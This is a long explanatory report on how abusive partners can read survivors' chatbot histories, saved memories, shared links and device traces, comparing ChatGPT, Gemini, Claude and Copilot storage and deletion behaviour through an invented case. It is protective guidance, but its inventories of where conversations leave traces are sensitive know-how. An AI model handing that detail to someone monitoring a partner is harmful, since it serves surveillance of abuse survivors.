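# Chat history, memory and shared accounts as a safety risk for users experiencing abuse

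## How an abusive partner comes to read a chatbot conversation

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT keeps a list of a user's past conversations, called the chat history, which anyone signed in to the account can open. This can be a hazard for a person whose partner abuses them, because the questions they may want to ask (is this behaviour normal, who would get the children, what does a small flat cost) are the ones the partner would most like to read. The partner often already knows the password or pays for the account, so he or she seldom has to break in.

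Domestic violence advocates use the term *survivor* for a person who is experiencing, or has experienced, abuse by a partner or former partner. *Coercive control* is a pattern of monitoring, isolation, threats and rules by which one partner dominates the other. It can occur without physical violence, as when a survivor has to hand over her phone every evening. *Technology-facilitated abuse* is the use of devices, accounts or online services to monitor, harass or control a person. *AI Chatbots Often Give Unsafe or Incomplete Advice to Survivors*, a notice from NYU's Tandon School of Engineering, gives as examples spyware on a phone, an ex who tracks someone's location and an abuser who controls someone's accounts. An abusive partner who reads a survivor's chats is committing technology-facilitated abuse, and routine reading is usually part of coercive control as well.

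*Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that 47% of women and 44% of men in the United States experience some form of partner violence during their lives. *A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018) gives one in three women and one in six men, citing a national survey from 2010 to 2012. The men's figure is more than twice as high in the later paper, probably more because of a change in what the surveys counted than a change in behaviour. Both pairs of figures cover partner violence in general and don't show how many survivors have partners who watch their phones or accounts.

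### An attacker who already has the password

Most computer security is designed to stop strangers. Yang and colleagues compare the conventional attacker with the intimate partner. The conventional attacker has advanced technical skill but usually has no physical access to the device and little knowledge of its passcode, and the defence is to patch the software. The intimate partner has less skill but usually does have physical access. His fingerprint may already be registered on the phone, from a time when that seemed natural, and if it is not, he can guess the passcode or demand it. Patching the software does not stop him because he is not exploiting a flaw in it.

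Freed and colleagues give the most detailed description of how this works in practice. With New York City's office to combat domestic violence, they ran 11 focus groups in English and Spanish with 39 survivors. They also interviewed 50 professionals (case workers, social workers, lawyers and police officers) who had together served hundreds more. Twenty participants described abusers who had bought the survivor's device, and 27 described abusers who controlled the survivor's accounts, often through a shared family phone plan. In 28 cases, the survivor had shared a password as proof of trust while the relationship was still good. When the relationship got worse, abusers used threats to get new passwords, such as telling the survivor to hand over the password or get out of the house. Twenty-six participants described "hacking", which mostly meant that the abuser knew his partner well enough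 to guess her password or answer her security questions.

These counts show how many people, survivors and professionals combined, raised each matter, so they are evidence that a route exists but not of how often abusers use it. The survivors were all women, and only one said she still lived with the abuser. That makes the study less applicable here, because a woman who is still at home is more likely to be asking a chatbot how to leave. The study also predates today's chatbots, but its account of access still holds up because it concerns passwords, bills and shared rooms, which have not changed much.

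Freed and colleagues drew from the interviews the idea of the *UI-bound adversary* (UI for user interface), someone who signs in as the rightful user would and then does only what the ordinary screens allow, without seeking special privileges or using forensic tools. Chatbots are very vulnerable to this kind of adversary because their ordinary screens are designed to let the signed-in person find, search and reread everything.

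Phone privacy is harder to protect because even non-abusive couples are often vague about it. Amirkhani, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Talking about privacy always feels like opening a can of worms*, interviewed 20 people about phones and privacy in non-abusive relationships. They found that partners often deliberately avoid the subject, some to keep the peace and some because asking for privacy looks like distrust. They also point out that access to a phone tends to be all or nothing, so a partner who has the code to choose music can also read the messages. If a survivor suddenly changes that code, the partner will therefore notice.

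### Four levels of access

How much a given precaution is worth depends on how far the partner's access reaches. It is useful to distinguish four levels.

1. **A glance or a few minutes with the screen.** The partner looks over a shoulder, or borrows the phone to check something.
2. **An unlocked shared device.** The partner can pick up the tablet or laptop at leisure, because it has no lock or because he knows the code.
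3. **The account itself.** The partner knows the password, or has a session open on another device, and can read the history from anywhere.
4. **Monitoring software or forced disclosure.** Software on the survivor's device reports what she does, or the partner makes her open the account in front of him.

Freed and colleagues documented routes of access but did not test defences, so the points below about protections are inferred from how each route works. Recorded cases of people reading a partner's chatbot history also inform these points, although none involved abuse.

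Locking the screen, closing the conversation, deleting it afterwards, or using a *temporary chat*, which stays out of the history unless the user saves it, all give some protection against a partner who glances at the device. A strong account password doesn't help, because the app is already signed in. Lindsey Hall, whose story appears in Bustle's *ChatGPT Encouraged My Partner To Break Up With Me*, borrowed her sleeping boyfriend's laptop to finish a work email and opened ChatGPT to check the tone. In the sidebar she saw that one of his conversations was titled "relationship issues and uncertainty", and she went on to read nearly two months of it. Freed and colleagues had proposed that designers review every feature from an abuser's point of view, and gave the example of an app that displays the user's recent locations on its welcome page. A sidebar of conversation titles exposes private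 information in a similar way, but it is harder to remove because ordinary users want it.

Someone who borrows a phone for a few minutes can also gain lasting access to the owner's chatbot account. A 27-year-old Nigerian man told Mofiyin, a writer for the site Zikoko, that he had handed his girlfriend his phone so she could ask ChatGPT to compare two cities. While she had it, she went through his history. He noticed her face change as she scrolled but thought nothing of it. She then signed in to his account on her own device, and some days later she sent him screenshots.

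A screen lock does not protect a conversation on a shared device that is already unlocked, and a fingerprint reader does not help if both partners' fingerprints are registered. Signing out of the assistant after each use can still work, as can keeping the conversation out of the history. Signing out fails if the browser has saved the password, and Freed and colleagues heard of abusers who got into a survivor's accounts this way. The partner may also find signs of the conversation elsewhere on the device, such as in the browser history.

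Freed and colleagues suggested that systems might learn to tell an abuser's behaviour from the owner's, and Yang and colleagues have since built a prototype for Android phones. It looks for use that does not resemble the owner's combined with a suspicious action, such as reading private content or changing account settings. In a controlled study with 27 participants, it raised false alarms 7.0% of the time when it had to make a single best guess about the action. An existing method that checks only identity did so 18.1% of the time, because it also flags harmless sharing, such as lending someone a phone to watch a video. The prototype gathers evidence for a survivor to review later with trained support staff, but it does not stop a partner from reading the chat.

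Securing a device doesn't protect a survivor's conversations once her partner has access to the account. She can clear the browser, lock the tablet or use a friend's phone, but if she signs in to the same account, the conversation will appear in the same history. One of the three people in Bustle's article, a 21-year-old it calls Claire, read her boyfriend's chats from another country using an email address and password he had once given her to organise his inbox. Someone with an open session can even read a conversation as it happens. Lifestyle.INQ's *How couples use ChatGPT to navigate relationships* relays a post from an anonymous Reddit user who, while arguing with her boyfriend, opened a laptop she had borrowed from him and found him feeding the argument to ChatGPT and sending her its replies. Nobody has verified the post, but there is nothing unusual about a borrowed laptop still being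 signed in to its owner's account.

A survivor can keep a conversation from her partner by using a separate account he does not know about, on a device he does not check, or by using a mode that never saves the conversation to the history. She can also change the password and end the other sessions, but he will know he has been shut out, and he may get back in. A case manager told Freed and colleagues about a survivor who could not recover her Facebook account because the security codes went to a phone number the abuser controlled. At least seven survivors said their abusers got into any new accounts they opened.

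The fourth level, monitoring software, defeats most of the remaining precautions. It may copy words as the survivor types them, so using a temporary chat or deleting the conversation later doesn't help. She needs a *safer device*, one the abusive partner has never handled, owned, paid for or been signed in to. It is hard to say how often such software is present. Fifteen participants in the New York study suspected it, three cases were confirmed, and nobody could name a product. A Partner's knowledge of a password would explain much of what looked like spyware. That is no reason for a survivor to dismiss the suspicion, or for an adviser to tell her to remove whatever she finds, because a partner who can no longer monitor her may become more violent.

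Forced disclosure works on any device the partner knows about, because a survivor under threat will open whatever is there. She is protected only if the conversation was never saved or took place on a device and an account he doesn't know about. Even then, she may have to explain an empty history. Similarly, Freed and colleagues could not tell whether abusers would be suspicious of systems that open a harmless set of files with one password and the real ones with another.

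### How often it happens

Nobody appears to have a good figure for how many people read a partner's chatbot conversations, let alone how many abusive partners do. *The New Relationship Minefield* (Haupt, 2026), a magazine article from October 2026, collected therapists' advice for people who had made painful discoveries in a partner's chats, which suggests the practice was familiar by then but doesn't show how common it was. The few individual stories come from people who chose to tell them, and each came to light because the person who read the chats confronted their partner or went public. These stories therefore leave out abusive partners who regularly read the chats in secret and use what they learn, and a survivor may never find out how such a partner knew.

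A survey would also be difficult because couples have no settled view of when looking at a partner's phone is wrong, as Amirkhani and colleagues note from earlier research. Two people might therefore answer the same question differently about the same act. For the moment, the better-supported reasons to take the risk seriously are that abusive partners go through phones and accounts, and that chat histories are now among the things they will find there.

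### What a chat log gives away

Browsing history can show that someone opened a page about custody. That may be bad enough, but the visit could have another explanation, such as a friend's divorce or a stray click. A chat log also records the user's thoughts at length, because people get better answers from an assistant when they explain themselves. IBTimes UK's *I'm Just Not Proud of Her* describes how Hall found her boyfriend's doubts about her looks, her work and her past eating disorder, along with his question about whether he ought to feel love after three and a half months. She could work out from this that he already had these doubts when she met his parents. Claire found that her boyfriend's latest question was how to explain their breakup, which he had not yet told her he was planning.

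These features all become dangerous when the log belongs to a survivor instead of the boyfriend. It may contain *disclosures*, meaning anything she tells the assistant that shows or implies abuse, help-seeking or a plan to leave. It has her account of what her partner did, in her own words, and perhaps the name of the friend who has offered a spare room. It also has the assistant's replies. When Hall read the boyfriend's log, the replies were harder to read than his questions because they seemed to agree with him. An abusive partner who reads that his conduct amounts to abuse, or that she should consider leaving, is likely to see the assistant as an ally of hers that he must deal with.

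An abusive partner can delete a chat log as well as read it. Nine survivors told Freed and colleagues that an abuser had found and deleted evidence they had collected. One had kept a journal on her phone of altercations and other incidents. Her abuser said the phone needed an update, forced her to give him the password and deleted the journal. A long conversation with a chatbot can easily become a similar record, which the survivor may want later. The OECD's *Private ChatGPT Conversations Used as Evidence in US Court Cases* (2026) reports that chat logs are already used as evidence in American courts. A survivor may therefore reasonably hesitate to follow advice to delete everything, since doing so could destroy useful evidence.

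### An invented case

This case is invented. Denise lives with Paul and their two children. The family tablet stays in the kitchen, everybody knows its code, and its assistant is signed in to an account that Paul opened and pays for. Denise uses the assistant over four weeks, mostly while Paul is at work.

In the first week, a user asks a chatbot whether it is normal for her husband to check the supermarket receipts and ring her three times during a shift. In the second week, she describes the night he took her phone away, gives the date, and asks whether that counts as abuse. In the third week, she asks how a court decides where children live and whether moving out first would count against her. In the fourth week, she asks about two-bedroom flats to rent near the school, gives her maximum rent, and asks how much deposit a landlord would want by the end of the month.

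Paul has the second and third levels of access without doing anything to get them. He can pick up the tablet, and he uses the same account on his own phone. He might come across the first conversation while looking for a recipe. By the fourth week he could read all of them in order on the train, and learn what Denise thinks of him, what she can afford, and roughly where and when she plans to go. If she locked the tablet or cleared its browser, the conversations would still be on his phone. If she changed the password, notice of the change would very likely go to his email address.

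## What chat history and memory keep, and what deletion removes

A single message to an assistant can leave copies in several parts of the account, and clearing one part usually leaves the copies in the others. ChatGPT is a good example because its maker, OpenAI, describes its storage at length on its help pages. As of autumn 2026, OpenAI also warns there that features differ by plan and region, so two survivors with ChatGPT accounts may see different settings.

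### One disclosure inside a ChatGPT account

Suppose Denise has just asked ChatGPT on her kitchen tablet about two-bedroom flats near the school, with the Memory feature on. The conversation goes into the chat history under a title. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, it stays there until someone deletes it, unless the account belongs to a workplace with its own rules. If Denise attached a file, such as a photo of a letting agent's form, ChatGPT may also save it in a separate area called Library (Space on some accounts), and deleting the chat does not delete that copy.

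Her rent limit and the location may then enter *persistent memory*, which an assistant stores apart from the chat and carries into later conversations. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes more than one form. A *saved memory* is a single item, such as "wants a two-bedroom flat near the school". Users can ask ChatGPT to save one, but it can also do so unprompted when it treats a detail as useful context, so Denise may have saved memories she never requested. The *memory summary* is an automatically written overview of what ChatGPT may use to personalise its replies. The newer version of Memory keeps updating this summary, while an older version, which some accounts can switch back to, relies on a list of saved items.

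ChatGPT can also draw on past chats without creating a saved item. OpenAI sets no separate storage limit on what ChatGPT can use this way, and the selection changes over time. Denise can't predict which of her four weeks of questions ChatGPT will draw on in later chats.

The disclosure may come up again when someone else uses the account, because people who share an account share its memory. ChatGPT looks for personal context when that is likely to improve a reply. If Paul, on his own phone, asks for cheap things to do with the children on Saturday, ChatGPT might suggest a free museum because the family is saving for a deposit on a flat. This example is inferred from how the feature works and is not a recorded incident, but it could happen without any malfunction.

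ChatGPT may list Sources below such a reply, meaning the past chat, saved memory, file or connected email that helped shape it. The reader can often open them. This helps most users check where a detail came from, but it would also give Paul a direct link from a question about Saturday to a conversation about moving out. He could also ask ChatGPT what it remembers about him and get an answer that is partly about Denise.

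### Controls that leave something behind

Deleting a ChatGPT conversation removes it from the account view at once, which should clear it from Paul's phone as well as the tablet. A saved memory made from the conversation may survive, because ChatGPT stores saved memories separately. Deleting only the saved memory leaves every mention of the same fact in past conversations. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* advises deleting both.

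Archiving a chat only removes it from the main list. OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT* recommends archiving to hide clutter, and tells users who can't find a conversation to check the archive. Archiving therefore does little to hide a chat from anyone who has the account open.

ChatGPT also has an option labelled "Don't mention this again". OpenAI says that it reduces future references to the information but leaves the original chat, file or email where it was. A survivor could easily mistake this for deletion, and ChatGPT may still mention the information in later replies.

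Turning Memory off leaves all past chats in place. If someone turns it back on, as Paul could on a shared account, ChatGPT may create new memories from the remaining chats. Some accounts have a narrower setting called Reference chat history. When a user turns that off, the information ChatGPT remembered from past chats is scheduled for deletion within 30 days, but the chats and saved memories stay. The "Delete and turn off memory" command deletes the remembered information shown in the summary but also leaves the chats.

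A clean memory summary does not prove that everything has been deleted. The summary can leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or from sources ChatGPT does not display individually, and ChatGPT may still use some of them. Users can also lock individual ChatGPT chats, but locking a chat does not remove information already added to Memory from it.

The setting most likely to mislead a worried user is "Improve the model for everyone", because switching it off sounds like a strong privacy measure. The setting is separate from memory and controls whether OpenAI may train its models on new conversations. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, switching it off neither deletes nor hides saved chats, so Paul would still see the same list.

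### Temporary chats

A temporary chat avoids most of this cleaning up because it stays out of the history, and it does not create or update memories unless the user saves it. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* describes two kinds. A personalised one can use existing memories, custom instructions (standing directions the user has written for ChatGPT) and plugins, while an unpersonalised one uses none of these. The user has to choose between them before sending the first message, and nobody can change the choice after that.

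Personalised and unpersonalised temporary chats give a new disclosure the same protection, but a personalised one can also bring up old material on the screen. If Denise opens a personalised temporary chat in the kitchen to ask about a school form, a reply could mention the flat from an ordinary chat the week before. An unpersonalised chat is safer when somebody may be looking over her shoulder.

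Saving the chat removes its protection by turning it into a regular chat, even if it started unpersonalised. If Memory is on, ChatGPT may then use it to personalise later replies. Attached files may also go to the Library. A survivor might save the chat to keep a dated account of what her partner did, but this would put the account in the history he reads. If she doesn't save it, she cannot reopen the conversation after leaving it, which is a problem if it contains a packing list or a solicitor's number.

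OpenAI can keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety reasons. Some custom versions of ChatGPT also send data to an outside service, which follows its own rules and may keep the data longer. In rare, high-risk situations, ChatGPT may use limited, safety-relevant context from previous conversations regardless of the personalisation settings. An assistant should therefore not promise a survivor that nothing carries over between chats.

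### How Gemini, Claude and Copilot differ

Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot have the same basic parts under different names. The main sources are Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and Microsoft's privacy pages for personal Copilot accounts. The table's last column is an inference. Because all four providers attach history and memory to an account, a second person signed in to it should see what its owner sees.

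| Assistant | Memory by default | Temporary mode | What deleting a chat removes | How long the provider keeps chats | What another signed-in person can open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, from OpenAI | Varies by plan, region and settings | Temporary chat, which the user can save | The chat, but not necessarily a saved memory made from it | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | History, archive, saved memories, memory summary, saved files |
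| Gemini, from Google | On at launch in Canada; Google relies on consent in the EU and UK | Temporary chat | The chat, its activity record and its use for personalisation, but not separately saved instructions | 18 months unless the user changes it; temporary chats 72 hours; human-reviewed chats up to 3 years | Recent chats, activity record, saved instructions |
| Claude, from Anthropic | On for personal plans, with sensitive topics off | Incognito chat, which the user cannot save | The chat, but not memory entries made from it | Up to 30 days after deletion; incognito chats 30 days; longer in some cases | History and the list of remembered topics |
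| Copilot, from Microsoft | On | None among the listed privacy controls | The chat; saved memories need a separate step | 18 months by default in the app before August 2026 | History, saved memories, an export of past activity |

Gemini's rule is the simplest for a survivor to follow. When Memory is on, Gemini may use sensitive information from her chats, but deleting a chat stops Gemini from personalising replies with it. Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* adds that deleting a conversation from the list of recent chats also deletes it from Gemini Apps Activity, the fuller record in the Google account. Facts a user has asked Gemini to save are in a separate list with its own delete button, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Any public link to a shared chat also has to be removed separately, because it still works after the chat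 is deleted. It is less clear whether memory is on by default in every country. Google switched on the use of past chats by default when it introduced the setting in Canada, but its privacy notice names consent as the legal basis for Memory under EU and UK law.

In 2026, Anthropic changed how deleting a conversation affects Claude's memory. Under the older system, Anthropic removed deleted conversations from memory within 24 hours, so a survivor who deleted a chat the same evening might have left nothing behind. Anthropic announced in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* that Claude now adds topics to memory during the chat, and that those entries stay when the user deletes the conversation. An advocate who still teaches the old rule would now be giving unsafe advice.

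By default, Claude does not save sensitive subjects such as health or religious beliefs. Anthropic's list of examples ends with "other similar areas" and does not include abuse. Claude does save the people and places in a user's life by default, so it might leave out a description of violence but save the name of a friend with a spare room. On a shared account, an abusive partner could also change the settings so that Claude saves sensitive topics.

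Claude gives users two ways to keep a conversation out of memory, and both are visible on the screen. An incognito chat has a black border and a label, according to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*. The user can instead turn memory off for one ordinary chat, but that chat stays in the history with a crossed-out icon beside its title. A partner scrolling through the history would see which chat the user had kept out of memory.

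Copilot's handling of memory has also changed. Microsoft said that turning off personalisation and memory in the earlier app made Copilot forget what it had remembered. In the version released on August 18, 2026, turning off saved memories leaves existing ones in place until the user deletes them. Saving is on by default. Copilot chats can also affect what other products show. Microsoft gives the example of a user who discusses holiday ideas and then sees related content on Bing and MSN. Chats about flats to rent could presumably have the same effect.

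One Microsoft account can also hold more than one Copilot history. Microsoft says that conversations started in Microsoft 365 Copilot under a personal account also appear in Copilot. But its *Manage your Copilot activity history in the privacy dashboard* gives separate deletion commands for the Copilot apps and for Copilot in programs such as Word, so someone clearing the account should check both.

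Household speakers also have their own records. The recording settings for Gemini for Home, Google's household assistant, are in Google Home History, separate from Gemini Apps Activity. Google warns that deleting Gemini Apps activity does not delete data in its other services, so clearing Gemini chats may not remove what a survivor has said to a speaker at home.

### What the provider keeps and what a partner can open

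People who ask whether a deleted chat is gone may want to know whether the company still has a copy or whether their partner can still read it. The answers often differ, and a survivor usually needs to know first whether their partner can read it.

*Server-side retention* means that a provider keeps copies of chats on its own systems after the user can no longer see them. When Denise deletes a chat, OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already separated the chat from her identity or has to keep it for security or legal reasons, such as a court order. Paul cannot get the chat back by signing in during those 30 days, because neither ChatGPT nor OpenAI's support staff can restore a deleted chat. Chats kept for longer can also be out of his reach. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have seen for up to three years, but disconnects them from the user's account.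 If a user allows her chats to be used for training, Anthropic may keep them for up to five years in a form that does not identify her, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. It may also keep chats that its automated systems flag as breaking its rules for up to two years. These periods matter to someone worried about the company, a data breach or a court.

A saved memory may have little bearing on how long a company keeps old chats, but Paul can read it in the settings. Provider reassurances can be accurate and still mislead a survivor about this risk. Microsoft tells Copilot users, "Your conversations and data will never be shared with other users." This refers to people using other accounts, so it doesn't cover a partner who signs in to the survivor's account.

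How much a partner can open depends on his level of access:

- With a glance, he can see the conversation on the screen, the titles beside it, and any reply that happens to use a memory. Deleting a chat removes its title, but a saved memory can still appear in a later answer.
- With an unlocked shared device, he has time to open the archive, the saved memories and the saved files. Deleting only the chat leaves all of these.
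- With the account itself, he can do the same from anywhere. He can also change the memory settings or request a copy of the account's data, and a copy he obtained before she deleted anything is out of her reach.
- With monitoring software, the provider's deletion rules hardly matter. If he forces her to open the account, he sees whatever is left in it, including saved memories she never asked for.

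### What is left after Denise deletes her chats

In the fourth week, Denise deletes her four conversations from the kitchen tablet and does nothing else. They disappear from the list on Paul's phone too. The account may still contain a saved memory about a two-bedroom flat, a line in the memory summary about money worries, the photo of the letting agent's form, and an earlier chat about receipts that she archived and forgot. Paul can open all of these. OpenAI may also keep the deleted conversations for up to 30 days, but Paul can't open them.

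ChatGPT has commands that delete every chat at once or clear the whole memory. They would be quick, but this is Paul's account, and they would wipe his conversations and memories along with hers. He would be almost certain to notice. Removing items one at a time is slower and less conspicuous, though it carries some risk too, since he may already have seen what she removes. OpenAI lists the places to clear without giving an order. A sensible order for Denise would be:

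1. Decide whether deleting anything is safe, with a domestic violence advocate if she can reach one. If she may need the conversations as evidence, she should first get a copy to somewhere Paul cannot look, because she won't be able to restore them.
2. Stop using the shared account for these questions. A separate account on a safer device is best. If she has only the tablet, an unpersonalised temporary chat that she never saves leaves less behind, but she has to close it before Paul comes in.
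3. Delete the conversations, including any in the archive or inside a project. They should go before the memories, because ChatGPT can draw on any chat that remains and may remember the same facts again.
4. Delete the related files from Library or Space. If an email or document in a connected app contains the same information, ChatGPT may still be able to use it, so that source needs attention as well.
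5. Delete the saved memories and the matching items in the memory summary, using the settings. She could also ask ChatGPT to forget them, but in an ordinary chat that request would itself become a new conversation in the history.
6. Check again later, since OpenAI says that deletions and memory updates can take time to work through.

As a last step, she could open a personalised temporary chat and ask ChatGPT what information it has about her housing plans. This type of chat can use existing memories but does not create new ones, and the question stays out of her history unless she saves the chat. If the answer mentions the flat, some information remains, but failing to mention it is weaker evidence that everything is gone, because ChatGPT does not bring up everything it can use.

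On Claude, a user is better off deleting individual memories before pausing the memory feature. Anthropic lets users delete single entries while memory is on, and pausing it keeps everything Claude has already stored. Pausing first would leave those entries in the account for whoever turns memory on again, even though it may feel more cautious.

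## Traces of a conversation outside the chat log

After a survivor deletes a conversation and the memories made from it, signs of it may remain outside the chat log. These *traces* can be on the device, in other accounts or on a household bill. Some show only that somebody used an assistant, while others reveal the subject or the text. A temporary chat prevents a few traces, but it does not affect the browser's history or files in the downloads folder.

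### An inventory by place

Domestic violence organisations describe many of these traces in their general advice on phones and browsers. StrongHearts Native Helpline's *Privacy Tips* covers phone accounts, Google activity and payment statements, and the Virginia Sexual and Domestic Violence Action Alliance's *Tech Safety and Privacy* covers downloads and viewing histories. myPlan, a safety-planning app, warns users about app purchases and family sharing. The entries below on notifications, thumbnails, keyboards, speakers and routers are inferences from how these usually work, and the details vary by device.

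The fourth column gives the least access a partner needs. Monitoring software could capture most of the device traces as they appear.

| Place | Trace | What it can show | Access needed | Does deleting the chat remove it? | What does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Browser history and address suggestions | Use of an assistant, with times; the subject, if the page title includes it | Unlocked shared device | No | Clearing the entries, which the partner may notice |
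| Device | Notifications and previews | A few words of text | A glance | Not always | Dismissing them; turning off previews stops new ones |
| Device | Thumbnails of recent apps | A picture of the last screen | A few minutes with the device | Not always | Closing the app in that view |
| Device | Downloads | The text, if the file is a saved reply or an export | Unlocked shared device | No | Deleting the file and emptying the bin |
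| Device | Keyboard suggestions | Names and unusual words the survivor has typed | A few minutes with the device | No | Resetting the words the keyboard has learned |
| Device | Saved pictures of the screen, as in Windows Recall | The text | Unlocked shared device, plus a face, fingerprint or PIN that it accepts | No | Deleting the pictures |
| Device | Leftover app data | Use of the app; sometimes text | Specialist tools | Not reliably | Removing the app and restarting clears some of it |
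| Linked accounts | Sign-in and export emails | Use of an assistant; the text, if an export is attached or linked | The email account | No | Deleting the emails, including from the bin |
| Linked accounts | Activity logs, such as Google's | Searches and sites, with times | The Google account | No | Deleting the entries there |
| Linked accounts | App-purchase history and family sharing | That someone installed an assistant | The partner's own account in the family group | No | Nothing, on Apple devices |
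| Linked accounts | Synced browser | The same as browser history, on another device | Any device signed in to that browser account | No | Deleting the synced entries |
| Linked accounts | Connected apps | The subject or text, as in a draft email or calendar entry | The connected account | No | Deleting the item in that app |
| Linked accounts | Public shared link | The whole conversation up to the moment of sharing | The link alone | Not on Gemini; other assistants may differ | Deleting the link, though copies may remain |
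| Linked accounts | Yearly recap or proactive summary | Themes from many chats | The assistant account, or a glance if it is on the screen | Not once the recap exists | Deleting the recap |
| Linked accounts | Advertising based on chats | The subject | A glance | Probably not | Deleting the advertising data |
| Household | Voice-assistant transcripts | The words spoken | The account that runs the speaker | Not usually | Deleting them in the speaker's own history |
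| Household | Phone bill and phone-account records | Numbers called or texted | Membership of the phone account | No | Nothing the survivor controls |
| Household | Bank or card statement | Payment for an assistant | The bank account | No | Nothing |
| Household | Router logs | The name of the service and the time, but not the text | Control of the router | No | Only the person who runs the router can clear them |

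A trace that shows only that someone used an assistant matters more in some households than in others. If everyone at home already uses ChatGPT for recipes, the partner learns nothing from seeing its name in a router log. If a second assistant appears on the survivor's phone, the partner may ask about it, and removing the app may not help. myPlan explains that people using Apple devices can hide an app from their purchase history but can't delete it from there, and that relatives can still see the hidden app through family sharing. Changing the family sharing settings may send the partner a notification. StrongHearts Native Helpline also warns that parental control software can keep a record of apps that someone installs and removes.

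A phone bill may list the calls a survivor makes after using an assistant, though it doesn't show what she typed. If the assistant gives her a solicitor's number and she rings it on a family plan, other members of the plan may be able to see the call. Deleting the call from her phone doesn't remove it from the phone company's record.

### Pictures of the screen

Windows Recall periodically saves pictures of the screen, called snapshots, and lets the user search them in ordinary language. It runs only on Copilot+ PCs, a class of newer Windows computers, and Microsoft still labels it a preview. Because Recall stores what was on the screen, a search for "custody" could bring up a conversation that the survivor deleted weeks ago or a temporary chat that never entered the assistant's history.

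According to Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*, Recall is off until each Windows user turns it on. The computer encrypts the snapshots and stores them on its own disk, and one Windows user cannot open another's. Opening Recall or changing its settings requires Windows Hello, the system's identity check. The user has to register a face or fingerprint first, but Pureinfotech's *Windows Recall* notes that someone can also pass the check with a PIN.

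These safeguards separate one Windows account from another, so they do little to protect someone who shares an account with their partner. If the partner knows the PIN, or registered his fingerprint when they bought the laptop, he can open Recall. He could even turn on snapshots himself. An ordinary Windows feature would then do some of what monitoring software does, and a security scan would not flag it.

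A survivor can check whether Windows Recall is saving snapshots by looking at the system tray, the row of small icons near the clock. Microsoft says a Recall icon appears there when a user has turned on saving, and that it changes when Recall is saving, paused or filtering something out. If there is no icon, saving is off for that Windows account, but other monitoring software may still be running.

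Recall does not save private browsing in Firefox, Chrome, Edge, Opera or other Chromium-based browsers, so a temporary chat in a private window should stay out of both the snapshots and the chat history. The same chat in an assistant's desktop app would not have this protection from Recall. The survivor could tell Recall to ignore the app, but the partner might then find the app's name in the list of exclusions in the settings.

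Excluding a website from Recall's snapshots is less reliable than using a private window. Recall ignores the site while it is in the current tab of a supported browser, but a snapshot may still include parts of it elsewhere, such as in a background tab or on the browser's history page. A tab title like "Moving out with children" could reveal a plan to leave. Recall also tries to omit passwords, card numbers and national identity numbers by default, but this filter can't be relied on to recognise a description of abuse.

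The user can delete all snapshots of one app or website at once, and Recall deletes the oldest snapshots when it reaches its storage limit. A partner who already looks at the snapshots may notice a gap.

### Shared links and public feeds

A shared link can expose a whole conversation to someone who has neither the survivor's device nor her password. When a user presses the share button, most assistants put a copy of the conversation at its own web address. Anyone with the link can open that copy, but not the rest of the account. A survivor might share a link to show her sister what the assistant told her about custody, or to email herself a record of an incident.

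In 2025, users of several assistants found that what they had shared was far more public than they thought. Meta released its AI app in late April with a public feed called Discover. SiliconANGLE's *Users of new Meta AI app unknowingly make chatbot logs public* (2025) reported that by June the feed contained people's addresses and details of court cases. A reporter for 404 Media, a technology news site, could link almost all of the chats to real people because users signed in through Instagram or Facebook. Meta replied that chats are private by default and that users can withdraw a post, according to *Meta AI searches made public*, a BBC report republished by Graphic Online.

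ChatGPT users had to choose to make a shared conversation visible to search engines, and a notice warned them what that meant. Morris (2025) reports in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* that thousands did so anyway, some perhaps meaning only to send a chat to friends or family. The conversations did not name their users directly, but several contained details specific enough to help identify them. OpenAI withdrew the option after press reports, and its security chief said the option had made it too easy to share things by accident.

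Grok, xAI's chatbot, gave no such warning. *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) reported that search engines had listed more than 370,000 of its shared chats by August 2025. The chats included medical and psychological questions and at least one password. Two users whom Forbes traced did not know their chats were public.

Nolan put the number of ChatGPT conversations on Google at over 4,500. A year later, in an article about Claude, she put it at almost 100,000. The higher figure may come from a fuller count, but the difference is too large to treat either as a firm total. Both figures count conversations that a search engine could find, not how often a hostile person found one.

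The problem returned in July 2026, when Reddit users discovered that one search phrase brought up shared Claude conversations, some with names and addresses. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details, showed up* counted at least 200. Anthropic said that it doesn't give search engines a directory of these pages, but that outside services may archive whatever users make public. *Users seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude showed up in Google search* (Nolan, 2026) found that many of the links still worked after they had disappeared from Google's results.

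An abusive partner is probably more likely to find a survivor's shared chat in her messages than through Google. A link she sent to her sister stays in their message thread, and one she emailed to herself stays in her inbox. If the partner finds either link, he can open the conversation without signing in to the assistant, and he can forward the link to his own phone. In ChatGPT, she can take down the shared page through the data controls, but this doesn't delete copies that someone has already made.

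### Recaps and advertisements

A recap can show a partner the subjects of old conversations that he would usually have to search for. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* describes an optional review of 2025 that picked out high-level themes from the user's conversations. The review was available on consumer plans in six countries to people who had used ChatGPT enough and had the memory settings "Reference saved memories" and "Reference chat history" turned on.

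An invitation to the review appeared on ChatGPT's home screen on phones and on the web, though the review did not open by itself. An eligible user could also ask for it in a chat. On a shared account, either partner could have opened it out of curiosity. A hypothetical line about a year of "housing, budgeting and family law" would tell an abusive partner a great deal without quoting any chat. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive matters such as health unless the user asks, but budgets and rents may not count as sensitive.

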